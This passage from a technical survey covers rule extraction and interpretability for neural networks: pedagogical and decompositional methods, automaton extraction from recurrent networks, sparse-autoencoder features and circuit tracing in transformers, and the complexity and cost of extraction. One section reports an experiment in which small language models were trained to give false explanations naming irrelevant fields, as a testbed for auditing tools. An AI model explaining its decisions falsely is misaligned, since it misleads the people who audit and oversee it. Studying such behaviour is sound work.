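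Rules like these are easy to understand only if their labels are accurate. *ERIC* (2020) extracts rules linking the filters of successive layers. It displays images that strongly activate each filter and relies on a person to label it. If a filter labelled "bed" also responds to sofas, a rule that uses it will mislead the reader even if it predicts the network's answers perfectly. ERIC can also become intractable as the number of layers grows.

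### What "model-agnostic" leaves out

A pedagogical method can query a convolutional network as easily as any other, but it still has to learn from the network's inputs and outputs. PedC5.0 would receive each 28-by-28 image as 784 separate features and produce conditions such as "pixel 406 is brighter than 0.3". A reader would still recognize a digit shifted two pixels to the right, but a rule with such conditions may no longer apply. TREPAN would also have to generate images, and because it draws each pixel separately, they would look mostly like noise. The network's outputs for them would reveal little about real digits.

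The type of output also matters. C5.0 predicts a class, so a network that predicts a house price needs a different learner, or someone has to divide the prices into ranges first. ECLAIRE has the same limitation, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues leave numerical predictions to future work.

A pedagogical method is independent of the architecture only as long as the inputs and outputs stay the same kind. In practice, the architecture and the kind of data often change together, because people choose convolutional networks mainly for images. If a network reads a table of patient data, replacing its ReLU units with sigmoid units requires no change to a pedagogical method. But moving from that table to X-rays means finding new features to write the rules in, whether the method is pedagogical or decompositional.

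### Networks designed for extraction

The opposite strategy is to fit the network to the extraction method. Holena found that every existing method for extracting fuzzy rules did this, using networks built for the purpose. Two 2026 papers take the idea further.

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses units that are themselves logical operators. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, each bias is a whole number, and the activation function returns the total z, cut off at 0 and 1. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values range from 0 to 1 and the basic operators are:

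not x = 1 − x

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x OR y = min(1, x + y)

A unit with p positive and n negative weights computes an AND of its inputs if its bias is 1 − p, and an OR if its bias is n. Inputs with negative weights are negated. In the original tomato network, for instance, the rule "red and not small" fits in one unit with a weight of 1 on red, a weight of −1 on small, and a bias of 0. The total is 1 for a red tomato that isn't small and 0 or −1 for every other tomato, so reading the rule from this unit involves no approximation.

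Training is the difficult part because ordinary training doesn't produce whole-number weights. Leandro compared three ways to force weights to whole numbers, using six small datasets with ten runs each. The first, a second-order training method, reached whole numbers in every run on one dataset and in none on another. The second rounds the weights throughout training, so it always produces whole numbers, but some of its units may not match an AND or an OR. Extraction then has to use the closest available formula, which makes the result approximate again.

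Leandro also adds shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that combines the two is always an AND or an OR if its bias ends up at −1 or 0, whatever the layer has learned. On heart disease data, the second-order method reached whole numbers in nine of ten runs with shortcuts and in none without them.

Only one formula in the experiments was exact throughout. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem, and classified 97.2% of test cases correctly:

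not (body_shape OR jacket_colour)

The formula doesn't specify which shape or colour it means, although each possible value has its own input. Average accuracy was also low, between 56% and 72% on every dataset for the first two training strategies. Leandro highlights a five-feature heart disease formula from the third strategy with 85.0% accuracy. But that strategy's ten reported runs averaged 60.0% with no variation, so the formula can't be from one of them. The method has so far handled only questions with two possible answers.

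*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a smaller student network to imitate an existing one. Each of the student's hidden units has a Bernstein polynomial as its activation function, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few learned coefficients. The method calculates where each curve peaks, dips or changes its bend, and uses those points, along with a regular grid, to divide the unit's input into ranges. That input is a weighted sum of the input features, and a condition in a rule requires the sum to fall within one range. ReLU has only one such point, so it would give the method much less information about where to divide the ranges.

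The ranges come only from the first hidden layer, where each total is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each rule predicts the class that the student most often gives to the training examples the rule covers, so later layers affect the rules through the student's answers. A shallow decision tree handles any input that no rule covers. Gamal El-Din and colleagues contrast their method with both families, but it is eclectic under the definitions used here.

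On the Adult income data, 29 to 85 rules covered 78–96% of the test cases. With the tree handling the rest, accuracy was 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points below the student's. On MAGIC, a physics dataset, one version of Bern2Edge had 44 rules and 84.4% accuracy, compared with 396 rules and 84.6% for ECLAIRE. Rule counts make Bern2Edge look simpler than it is, because one condition can combine up to three features on MAGIC and seven on Adult. The comparison also omits PedC5.0, which had only 58 rules and 82.8% accuracy on MAGIC in experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

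Gamal El-Din and colleagues appear to have made an error in their fidelity comparison. They give ECLAIRE's fidelity on MAGIC as 89.4%, but the original paper reports 87.4%. Their figures for ECLAIRE, DeepRED and REM-D all match the original results for a breast cancer task instead. Correcting them would widen Bern2Edge's lead, since its 44 rules have a fidelity of 91.8%.

That figure appears to measure how often the rules agree with the student. Anyone explaining the original network also needs to know how often the student agrees with it. If the student and the original network agreed on 95% of inputs, the rules could match the original on as few as 87%.

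## Recurrent networks and transformers

The rules so far have described a fixed list of inputs, such as a tomato's colour and size. A network that processes text or DNA has no such list, because its inputs are sequences of varying length. The same pattern can also occur anywhere in a sequence, so a rule about the fifth symbol is little help when the pattern starts elsewhere.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores a list of numbers, the hidden state, between steps. At each step it applies the same function g to the previous hidden state and the new symbol:

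h_t = g(h_(t−1), x_t)

After the last symbol, a classifier turns the hidden state into an answer. An analyst could treat the recurrent network as a feedforward network with one layer per symbol, but would then need a new set of rules for every input length.

Researchers usually explain such a network with a deterministic finite automaton instead. This is a machine with a fixed set of states, including one starting state. For each state and symbol, it has exactly one next state, and each state either accepts or rejects the word read so far. The automaton below starts in state 1 and accepts every word of a's and b's that doesn't contain "aa".

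| State | Word so far | Next state on a | Next state on b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no "aa", doesn't end in a | 2 | 1 | accept |
| 2 | no "aa", ends in a | 3 | 1 | accept |
| 3 | contains "aa" | 3 | 3 | reject |

These three lines give the answer for a word of any length. An analyst can extract such an automaton from the network's hidden states or from its answers.

### Grouping hidden states

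Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, describe the usual way to build an automaton from hidden states:

1. Run sample words through the network and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded states into k groups with a clustering algorithm. Each group becomes a state of the automaton.
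3. For each group and symbol, record which group the network moves to next.
4. Decide by majority vote whether each group accepts or rejects.
5. Merge any states that behave identically from then on.

Suppose the hidden state of a network for the "no aa" language is one number. It is close to 0 when the word doesn't end in a, close to 0.4 after a single a, and close to 1 once "aa" has appeared. With k = 3, the groups match the three states in the table.

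With k = 2, the values near 0 and 0.4 fall into the same group. Reading an a from 0 leads to 0.4, in the same group, but reading an a from 0.4 leads to 1, in the other group. The automaton can have only one next state for each group and symbol. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), a common solution is to keep the most frequent transition. If most of the a's in the sample follow a b, the automaton never leaves the merged group and accepts every word.

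An older method, which Omlin and Giles published in 1996, divides the range of each number in the hidden state into q equal intervals. This divides the possible hidden states into q^d groups, where d is the number of numbers in the hidden state. With q = 2, eight numbers give 256 groups, and 50 give more than a quadrillion.

Grouping hidden states is decompositional under the definitions used here, because it works from activations. Other papers use the term differently. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) follows a survey that reserves "decompositional" for rules about individual neurons and calls rules about whole hidden layers "compositional". Ras and colleagues use "decompositional" for a 2017 method by Murdoch and Szlam that extracts rules from an LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network.

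### Learning an automaton from queries

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton from two kinds of query. In a membership query, it submits a word and receives "accept" or "reject". In an equivalence query, it submits a whole automaton and receives either confirmation that the automaton is right or a counterexample, a word that the automaton gets wrong.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network to answer both membership and equivalence queries. Membership queries are easy because the network only has to classify the word.

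On the "no aa" network, L* begins by trying the empty word, "a" and "b". The network accepts all three, so L* builds an automaton with one state that accepts everything. An equivalence query then returns the counterexample "aa". L* learns from this that adding an a to the end of a word can reveal a difference, so it tests every word with and without that ending:

| Word | Network's answer | Answer with an a added | State |
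|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | 1 |
| b | accept | accept | 1 |
| a | accept | reject | 2 |
| ab | accept | accept | 1 |
| aa | reject | reject | 3 |
| aaa | reject | reject | 3 |
| aab | reject | reject | 3 |

Words with the same pair of answers share a state, which gives the correct three-state automaton.

The equivalence query is the difficult part, because nobody can compare the automaton with the network on infinitely many words. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) notes that systematic testing can establish whether an automaton is equivalent to a black box if the size of the black box's corresponding automaton is known. That size is usually unknown for a trained network. In the extended version of their paper (2024), Weiss and colleagues add that some recurrent networks can count, so there may be no finite automaton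 that matches them.

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to try random words until the network and the automaton disagree. This keeps the method purely pedagogical, but it can take a long time when the two are nearly the same. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) proposes merging compatible states instead, which requires neither equivalence queries nor a preset number of states.

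### An equivalence check that uses hidden states

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries by building a second automaton from groups of hidden states. They explore both automata side by side, and when the two conflict, they run the relevant words through the network to find which is wrong.

All the hidden states start in one group. The search doesn't continue from a group it has already visited, so on the "no aa" network it tries only the empty word, "a" and "b", and finds no counterexample to the one-state automaton. To prevent this, the user supplies one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, as possible counterexamples. If the rejected word is "aa", L* moves on to the three-state automaton.

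The search now finds that the empty word and "a" lead to different states of the L* automaton but to the same group of hidden states. To resolve this conflict, the method appends "a" to both words and runs the results, "a" and "aa", through the network. The network accepts "a" and rejects "aa", as the L* automaton does, so the grouping must be too coarse. The method splits the group and restarts the comparison. If the network had classified either word differently from the L* automaton, that word would have become a counterexample.

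The first split is deliberately fine-grained, producing up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups in the experiments. Each later split adds one group. Every counterexample is genuine because the network itself has classified it, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

Weiss and colleagues say that their method makes no assumptions about the network's internal configuration. It treats the function g as a black box, so it works unchanged on LSTMs and GRUs, two common types of recurrent network. But it also reads the hidden state after each symbol, which makes it eclectic under the definitions used here. Thrun's method also uses a network's internals without being tied to one architecture.

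### What access to hidden states adds

An experiment by Weiss and colleagues comes close to isolating how much the hidden states help. They trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. They then ran L* on each network twice, once with the hidden-state check and once with random words. Each run was limited to 400 seconds. The table gives the automaton's fidelity on the network's training words and the deepest nesting it handled correctly.

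| Network | Fidelity, hidden-state check | Fidelity, random words | Depth, hidden-state check | Depth, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

The networks classified all their training words correctly. Unbalanced words made up 36% of one training set and 43% of the other, so an automaton that accepts everything would have had a fidelity of 64% on the first and 57% on the second. On the GRU, the hidden-state check found ten counterexamples and random sampling found two. One of the ten was an unbalanced word that the GRU wrongly accepted, despite its perfect score on about 44,600 training words.

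Methods that only group hidden states did much worse. K-means clustering with up to 100 groups produced automata that only roughly followed the parentheses to a depth of three. Weiss and colleagues also tried Omlin and Giles's intervals on networks trained on randomly generated ten-state automata. After 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata were still incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states. L* with the hidden-state check, limited to 30 seconds on networks of this kind, recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on in 36 of a wider set of 54 such experiments.

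Dave and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about L*. They trained more than 3,000 recurrent networks of four types on simple artificial languages and on balanced brackets, then compared L* with two clustering algorithms. On the simple languages, L* and clustering produced about equally accurate automata when the networks were well trained. But L* sometimes produced an automaton with more than 200 states for a language that needs four, while the clustering automata usually had fewer than ten. On brackets, clustering was more accurate, and some L* automata did worse than guessing.

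These scores measure accuracy on the true language, so they don't show which automata better describe the networks. This matters most for the networks that Dave and colleagues stopped training early, which were at most 90% accurate. A perfect automaton for the language would disagree with such a network on at least 10% of the test words. A larger automaton might be reproducing the network's errors.

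A large extracted automaton can also be unfaithful to its network. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training words or 2,000 test words. Their extraction ran out of time, and the last automaton it completed had 134 states but did little better than guessing on the training words. The method did quickly find a useful counterexample, "25.net", which the LSTM accepted even though it isn't an address.

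### What a transformer adds

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token's position, called the residual stream, instead of updating a single hidden state symbol by symbol. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back to it. At the end, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

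Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. A decompositional account has to cover both parts and the residual stream that connects them.

Attention is the part that earlier methods are least able to handle. Each attention head, one of several that work in parallel, gives every position i a score s_i and a value v_i, and computes:

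attention to i = e^(s_i) / (sum over j of e^(s_j))

output = sum over i of (attention to i × v_i)

The scores depend on the text, so the connection between two positions has no fixed weight. Suppose a unit helps predict "English" after "speaks". "Toronto" has a score of 2 and a value of +1, "Montreal" has a score of 3 and a value of −1, and four other tokens have scores and values of 0. The unit is active when the output is above 0.

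| Cities earlier in the text | Attention to Toronto | Attention to Montreal | Output | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto once | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | active |
| Toronto once, Montreal once | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.40 | inactive |
| Toronto three times, Montreal once | 0.48 (total) | 0.43 | 0.05 | active |

Subset search would add a fixed amount for "Toronto", but here the amount drops from 0.65 to 0.23 when "Montreal" appears. The MLP blocks look more familiar, but they take hundreds of continuous numbers as input. Automata don't solve the problem either. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that attention allows patterns that the traditional formalisms for recurrent networks can't capture.

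### Rules for attention features

The rules of Friedman and colleagues refer to features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

They then look for three kinds of rule, which match the three lines of the example above. In a skip-gram rule, one feature followed later by another activates an output feature, as with "Toronto … speaks". In an absence rule, a third feature suppresses this effect, as "Montreal" does. A counting rule depends on how often features occur.

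The method calculates a value score and an attention score directly from the model's weights. The value score measures how strongly an earlier feature promotes the output feature, and the attention score measures how much attention a later feature directs to the earlier one. The method keeps the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores, pairs each with the 100 later features that attend to it most, and ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. One ranking uses the product of the two scores, and the other uses a small sample of text to estimate how much each pair affects the output feature. The final description is a list of skip-grams, and it predicts that the output feature is active if any of them matches.

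Friedman and colleagues tested these lists on 100 features from every attention head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. For each feature, they collected the 100 text passages that activated it most and 100 that didn't activate it, and used half for testing. They report that around 100 skip-grams describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers were harder to describe and needed more rules.

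This test is easier than predicting where a feature is active in ordinary text, because it leaves out passages that activate the feature weakly and half of its examples are positive. Suppose a list catches every positive case but also wrongly flags 5% of the negative ones. In a balanced test, about 95% of its positive predictions are right. If the feature is active at only 1% of positions in ordinary text, about 17% of them are right.

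The skip-gram lists also omit the other two kinds of rule. For most of the features they examined, Friedman and colleagues found another feature that could act as a suppressor and was present in 5% to 25% of the passages containing the skip-gram. One feature responds to web addresses through the skip-gram "://" followed by "com", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. A person looking only at passages that activate the feature would probably miss this exception.

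Friedman and colleagues cite the 1995 taxonomy but don't call their own method decompositional. Using the term for their rules, or for circuit tracing, extends this report's definitions to newer work. Their measurements concern single features, and even a perfect list of rules for every feature would leave the MLP blocks unexplained. The researchers present their work as a first step towards describing the whole model.

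### Circuit tracing with a replacement model

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) describes an ordinary transcoder as a wider layer that imitates an MLP block while activating only a few of its features at a time. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the cross-layer version reads the input to one MLP block, predicts that block's output, and contributes to the outputs of all later blocks.

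A trace produces an attribution graph for one prompt. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, calculates how strongly each active feature and input token directly affects the other features and the scores for the next token. The user can then set a feature to a different value and see whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

The replacement model has two versions, and fidelity means something different for each. The full version uses only the transcoder's predictions, and its fidelity is the share of prompts on which its most likely next token matches the original model's. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, gives this as 50% with the largest transcoder. That is much better than guessing, because a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens, but the full version still predicts a different token on half of the prompts.

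The local version adds the transcoder's errors back. If an MLP block outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the local version adds the missing 0.8 as an error node. It therefore gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is. This agreement isn't evidence for the explanation, because the graph doesn't explain the error nodes. The errors would be different on another prompt.

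The method also doesn't explain attention. It keeps the attention pattern from the original prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. Friedman and colleagues designed their rules partly to address this, and they note that another group extended attribution graphs to attention in 2025.

A replacement can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent the steps the model takes. Suppose a model works out B from A in an early layer and C from B in a later one. A cross-layer transcoder can detect A and write both B and C directly, so the graph shows A causing C without going through B. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a report on a one-week project, found this problem in a small artificial model whose true steps were known. The usual penalty for having too many active features encouraged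 it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

### Internals and behaviour on the same language models

Comparisons between the two approaches are easy to get wrong, because a tool that reads a model's internals may seem useful when a few ordinary questions would have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Pando* to prevent this. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes/no decisions according to a hidden decision tree, in tasks such as buying a car or choosing a film. Each input had ten named fields, of which the tree used between one and four.

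A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give false explanations that named irrelevant fields, and a third received no training in explanation. For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to the other 90 inputs. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received the model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool.

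The table gives the fidelity of the predictions. Every method worked from the same ten answers. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the model's answer is to each field, and RelP is a refined gradient method.

| Information used | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
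| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations were the most useful information. In the other two groups, gradient methods helped by about three to five percentage points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, although they use far more of the model's internals than its answers do. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores depended on whether the hidden rule used a field, while most other tools mainly reflected which field it was. The SAE and transcoder features may also have come from the model before fine-tuning, which would make the new rule harder for them to represent.

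The last row shows a purely pedagogical method that finds decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combines their votes. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The comparison favored it because it used the fact that the hidden rule was a tree, which an analyst normally wouldn't know. Still, on these models the choice of learner mattered about as much as access to the internals.

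Zhong and colleagues call their methods "black-box" and "white-box". The white-box runs also used the model's answers, so they are eclectic by this report's definitions. The experiment therefore doesn't test a purely decompositional method, and it also doesn't let the analyst choose the queries. In the groups without truthful explanations, RelP's lead over the answers alone was about ten points with three answers and narrowed as the number of answers increased.

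There is a mathematical reason why the advantage has to disappear eventually. Let D be the queries and answers so far, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictor:

gain in fidelity from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(…) is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X provide. If it is 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the tool can raise fidelity by at most 10 percentage points. If an analyst has already tried every possible input, the term is zero and internals can't improve the predictions, though they can still show how the model reaches its answers.

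The benefit was larger for finding the relevant fields than for predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues scored field-finding with F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. In the models without explanation training, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predicting the answers requires knowing the rule's thresholds as well as its fields. On trees with four fields, every method was right only 57–61% of the time.

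The results come from a small model with artificial rules and clearly labelled inputs, so they may not carry over to larger models. Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits would be harder, so the failure of most tools here is a bad sign.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe their own features and internal causes, using the results of existing interpretability techniques as the correct answers. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But any errors in the interpretability results would also be in the training data, so a model could learn to repeat them.

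## What each approach costs to compute

Explaining a network can involve three kinds of work: searching for rules, running the network, and reading the result. Methods differ in which kind is the problem. NN2Rules never has to run the network, for example, but when Lal and Mithal applied it to the income data, they got 12,802 rules to read.

### Counting inputs and premises

With n yes/no features, there are 2^n possible inputs. For each feature, a premise can require "yes", require "no" or leave the feature out, so there are 3^n possible premises, including the empty one.

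| Features | Possible inputs | Possible premises |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 206 trillion |

If a small network can process 100,000 inputs per second, trying every input takes about ten seconds with 20 binary features, three hours with 30 and four months with 40. TREPAN samples inputs instead of trying them all. The promoter problem has 57 positions, each holding one of four DNA letters, so there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences. If TREPAN uses 1,000 inputs per test, a tree with 15 tests needs about 15,000 inputs.

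Access to the weights makes the search much smaller for a single on/off unit. The sign of each weight shows which value of the input helps turn the unit on, so a rule for when the unit is on either requires that value or leaves the input out. With 20 inputs, this reduces the number of possible premises from about 3.5 billion to about a million, which is how many sets Towell and Shavlik's subset search may have to consider for each unit.

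Finding one shortest on-rule is even easier. The analyst adds conditions in order of weight, largest first, until they guarantee that the unit is on. Listing all the on-rules can take far longer, because there may be so many. If a unit is on whenever at least 10 of its 20 inputs are present, it has 184,756 on-rules with 10 conditions each, and none of them is redundant.

This shortcut doesn't extend to a whole network, where the same feature can help to turn on one hidden unit and turn off another.

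### What the shortcuts give up

The table shows how three common restrictions would reduce the search with 20 yes/no features.

| Restriction | Candidates left | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Allow at most three conditions per premise | 9,921 premises | Rules that need four or more conditions |
| Remove ten of the features | 59,049 premises | Any effect of the removed features |
| Sort one unit's weights into two groups of ten | 121 combinations of counts | Differences between weights in the same group |

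Limiting the length of rules works well if the network has short rules. But if the network outputs "yes" when at least ten of 20 features are present, a search limited to three conditions per rule finds no rules, because three conditions can never determine the output.

Removing features reduces both the search and the reading, but, as with DeepRED, the analyst has to check the rules against the original network.

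Grouping weights, as the M-of-N method does, reduces computation the most here because only the number of active inputs in each group matters. With two groups of ten links, each count runs from 0 to 10, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations.

Adding hidden units can cause the same kind of growth as adding features. Holena's algorithm for extracting fuzzy rules approximates each activation function with m straight pieces, then considers every combination of pieces across the hidden units. With three pieces, ten hidden units have up to 59,049 combinations and 20 have up to 3.5 billion. Later steps take even more computation. Holena suggests keeping only the regions of the input space that contain a training example, which limits the number of regions to the number of examples. The resulting rules would have no basis in regions without training data, such as the one containing the small red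 tomato in the earlier examples.

### Hardness in the worst case

Better programming can speed up these searches, but only to a limit. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

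*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) shows, according to Zhou's summary, that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting rules directly from data. But finding one shortest on-rule for a single on/off unit is easy, as shown above, so hardness depends on the kind of network and on what the analyst asks for.

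A simple construction shows where the difficulty can come from. Take a list of requirements such as "P or not Q or R", and give each requirement its own hidden unit. For this one, the total could be:

z = P − Q + R + 0.5

The unit is off only when P and R are 0 and Q is 1. The output unit gives "yes" only when every hidden unit is on. Sound and complete rules for this network would immediately show whether any input meets all the requirements, because they would include a rule for "yes" only if one did. Deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-hard problem, so no extraction method can always produce sound and complete rules quickly unless that problem can also be solved quickly. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) uses a similar construction to prove that even checking a finished rule is hard in the worst case.

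Each hidden unit in this network is easy to read because it has only three shortest on-rules: P, not Q, and R. Combining the rules is difficult because, with 100 requirements, choosing one on-rule for each hidden unit gives 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) combinations before any simplification.

Query-based methods also have a hard worst case. Suppose a network with 20 yes/no inputs answers "yes" to only one combination. Someone limited to queries may have to try all 1,048,576 inputs to distinguish it from a network that always answers "no". If the network is a single unit with weights of 1 and −1, someone who can see the weights can read the combination from their signs. Access to the internals saves up to a million queries in this example, but it doesn't make the network of requirements easy in general.

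A pedagogical method also has to learn rules from the outputs it collects, which is the second problem in Zhou's summary. C5.0 and TREPAN are fast because they choose one test at a time instead of comparing all possible trees, so they can't guarantee the smallest or most faithful tree.

Explaining a single answer can also be hard. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies which inputs are enough to settle an answer with a given probability when the others vary at random. For a big red tomato, fixing the colour gives "ripe" for two of the three sizes, so colour alone settles the answer with 67% probability. Fixing both features raises this to 100%.

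Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of at most k such inputs exists is complete for the class NP^PP. Problems in this class combine a search over sets with a counting problem for each set, and researchers generally believe that some of them are harder than any problem in NP. The proof covers Boolean circuits, which are a special case of neural networks.

Accepting a slightly larger set doesn't make the problem much easier in the worst case. Using all d inputs gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one. Unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any fixed α above 0. When α is small, that factor is only a little better than the one from using every input.

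### Finding circuits

A circuit is a part of the network that produces some behaviour on its own. Finding one means searching over sets of the network's components instead of sets of premises. The original tomato network has two hidden units, and each can be kept or removed by setting its activation to 0, so there are four sets to test.

| Hidden units kept | Output total for medium or big red tomatoes | Output total for all others | Same six answers as the full network? |
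|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | −1 | no |
| n1 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| n2 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| both | 1 | −1 | yes |

Either unit alone is enough, so this network has two smallest circuits, and an analyst who stops at the first will miss the other. The exhaustive test takes 24 runs, one for each of the four sets on each of the six tomatoes. A network with 112 hidden units has about 5 × 10³³ sets. Even limiting the search to circuits with exactly five units leaves about 134 million candidates, each of which needs testing on many inputs.

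In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) report proofs about the related task of understanding a cognitive system through its circuits. They conclude that the task is computationally hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and that approximation doesn't avoid this difficulty.

Researchers looking for circuits in neural networks mostly rely on heuristics, which are search procedures without a guarantee of finding the best answer. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) raise concerns about whether these heuristics scale and whether the resulting circuits are faithful. They use parameterised complexity theory, among other tools, which examines whether a hard problem becomes manageable when some quantity, such as circuit size, is small. This matters because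 much of the hope for circuit discovery rests on the hypothesis that networks implement their abilities in small circuits.

### Running times on a laptop

Worst-case results don't predict how long a method will take on a particular network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured running times on a 2016 MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory and a four-core 2.7 GHz Intel i7 processor. ECLAIRE could run up to six threads in parallel. The researchers stopped any experiment that took more than six hours.

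The table gives average times in seconds over five rounds of cross-validation. The DeepRED variant uses C5.0 instead of the original C4.5. XOR is the artificial task with ten features, of which only the first two matter.

| Task | Examples | Features | PedC5.0 | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 116 | 391 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 1,980 | 1,000 | 21 | 61 | 155 | 329 |
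| Breast cancer, tumour type | 1,695 | 1,004 | 17 | 54 | 129 | 523 |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 10 | 2.7 | 58 | 356 | 708 |
| MiniBooNE | 130,065 | 50 | 87 | 2,931 | 2,981 | 3,983 |
| Letters | 20,000 | 16 | 4.7 | 473 | 1,577 | 2,849 |

PedC5.0 was the fastest on every task, although it found no useful rules on XOR. ECLAIRE took about 22 times as long on MAGIC and 34 times as long on MiniBooNE.

Running the network accounted for very little of this. On MAGIC, PedC5.0 took only 0.2 seconds longer than C5.0 trained on the true labels, and most of that difference was presumably spent getting the network's answers. This suggests that the network processed very roughly 80,000 inputs per second. With a large language model or a paid service, each query takes far more time or money, so running the network could easily account for the largest share of the total.

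The slower methods needed heavy pruning to finish. This was controlled mainly by the minimum number of examples C5.0 needs before it splits a node. On MAGIC, the best minimum was 15 for PedC5.0, 50 for ECLAIRE, and 700 for both REM-D and the DeepRED variant. On MiniBooNE, the minimum was about 100 for ECLAIRE, 3,250 for REM-D, and 3,900 for the DeepRED variant. Even ECLAIRE took over six hours on MiniBooNE when the minimum was below about 65.

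These settings make the speed comparison difficult to interpret. ECLAIRE and REM-D took almost the same time on MiniBooNE, but REM-D was building much cruder trees and would probably not have finished at ECLAIRE's setting. On the other hand, ECLAIRE's elapsed time understates its computation because it could spread its work over several threads. REM-D and DeepRED can't do this because they process the layers in order.

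On letter recognition, REM-D and the DeepRED variant needed at least 6,000 examples, more than the dataset contains for any letter. REM-D ran for 26 minutes and the DeepRED variant for 47, and both produced rules no better than guessing. The DeepRED variant also used an average of 46 GB of memory, nearly three times what the laptop had, so moving data to and from disk may have slowed it down.

The times in the table leave out the search for good settings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried 11 settings for ECLAIRE on MiniBooNE. If every setting took as long as the best one, testing them all with five rounds of cross-validation would take about 45 hours. The same calculation for PedC5.0, with ten settings, gives a little over an hour.

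An analyst can make ECLAIRE run faster by using less training data or fewer hidden layers. On MiniBooNE, halving the training data roughly halved both the running time and the number of rules, and fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point. The running time fell by less than ECLAIRE's worst-case bound, which drops by a factor of eight when the data is halved. Using only every third hidden layer also halved the time and the number of rules, with little loss of fidelity.

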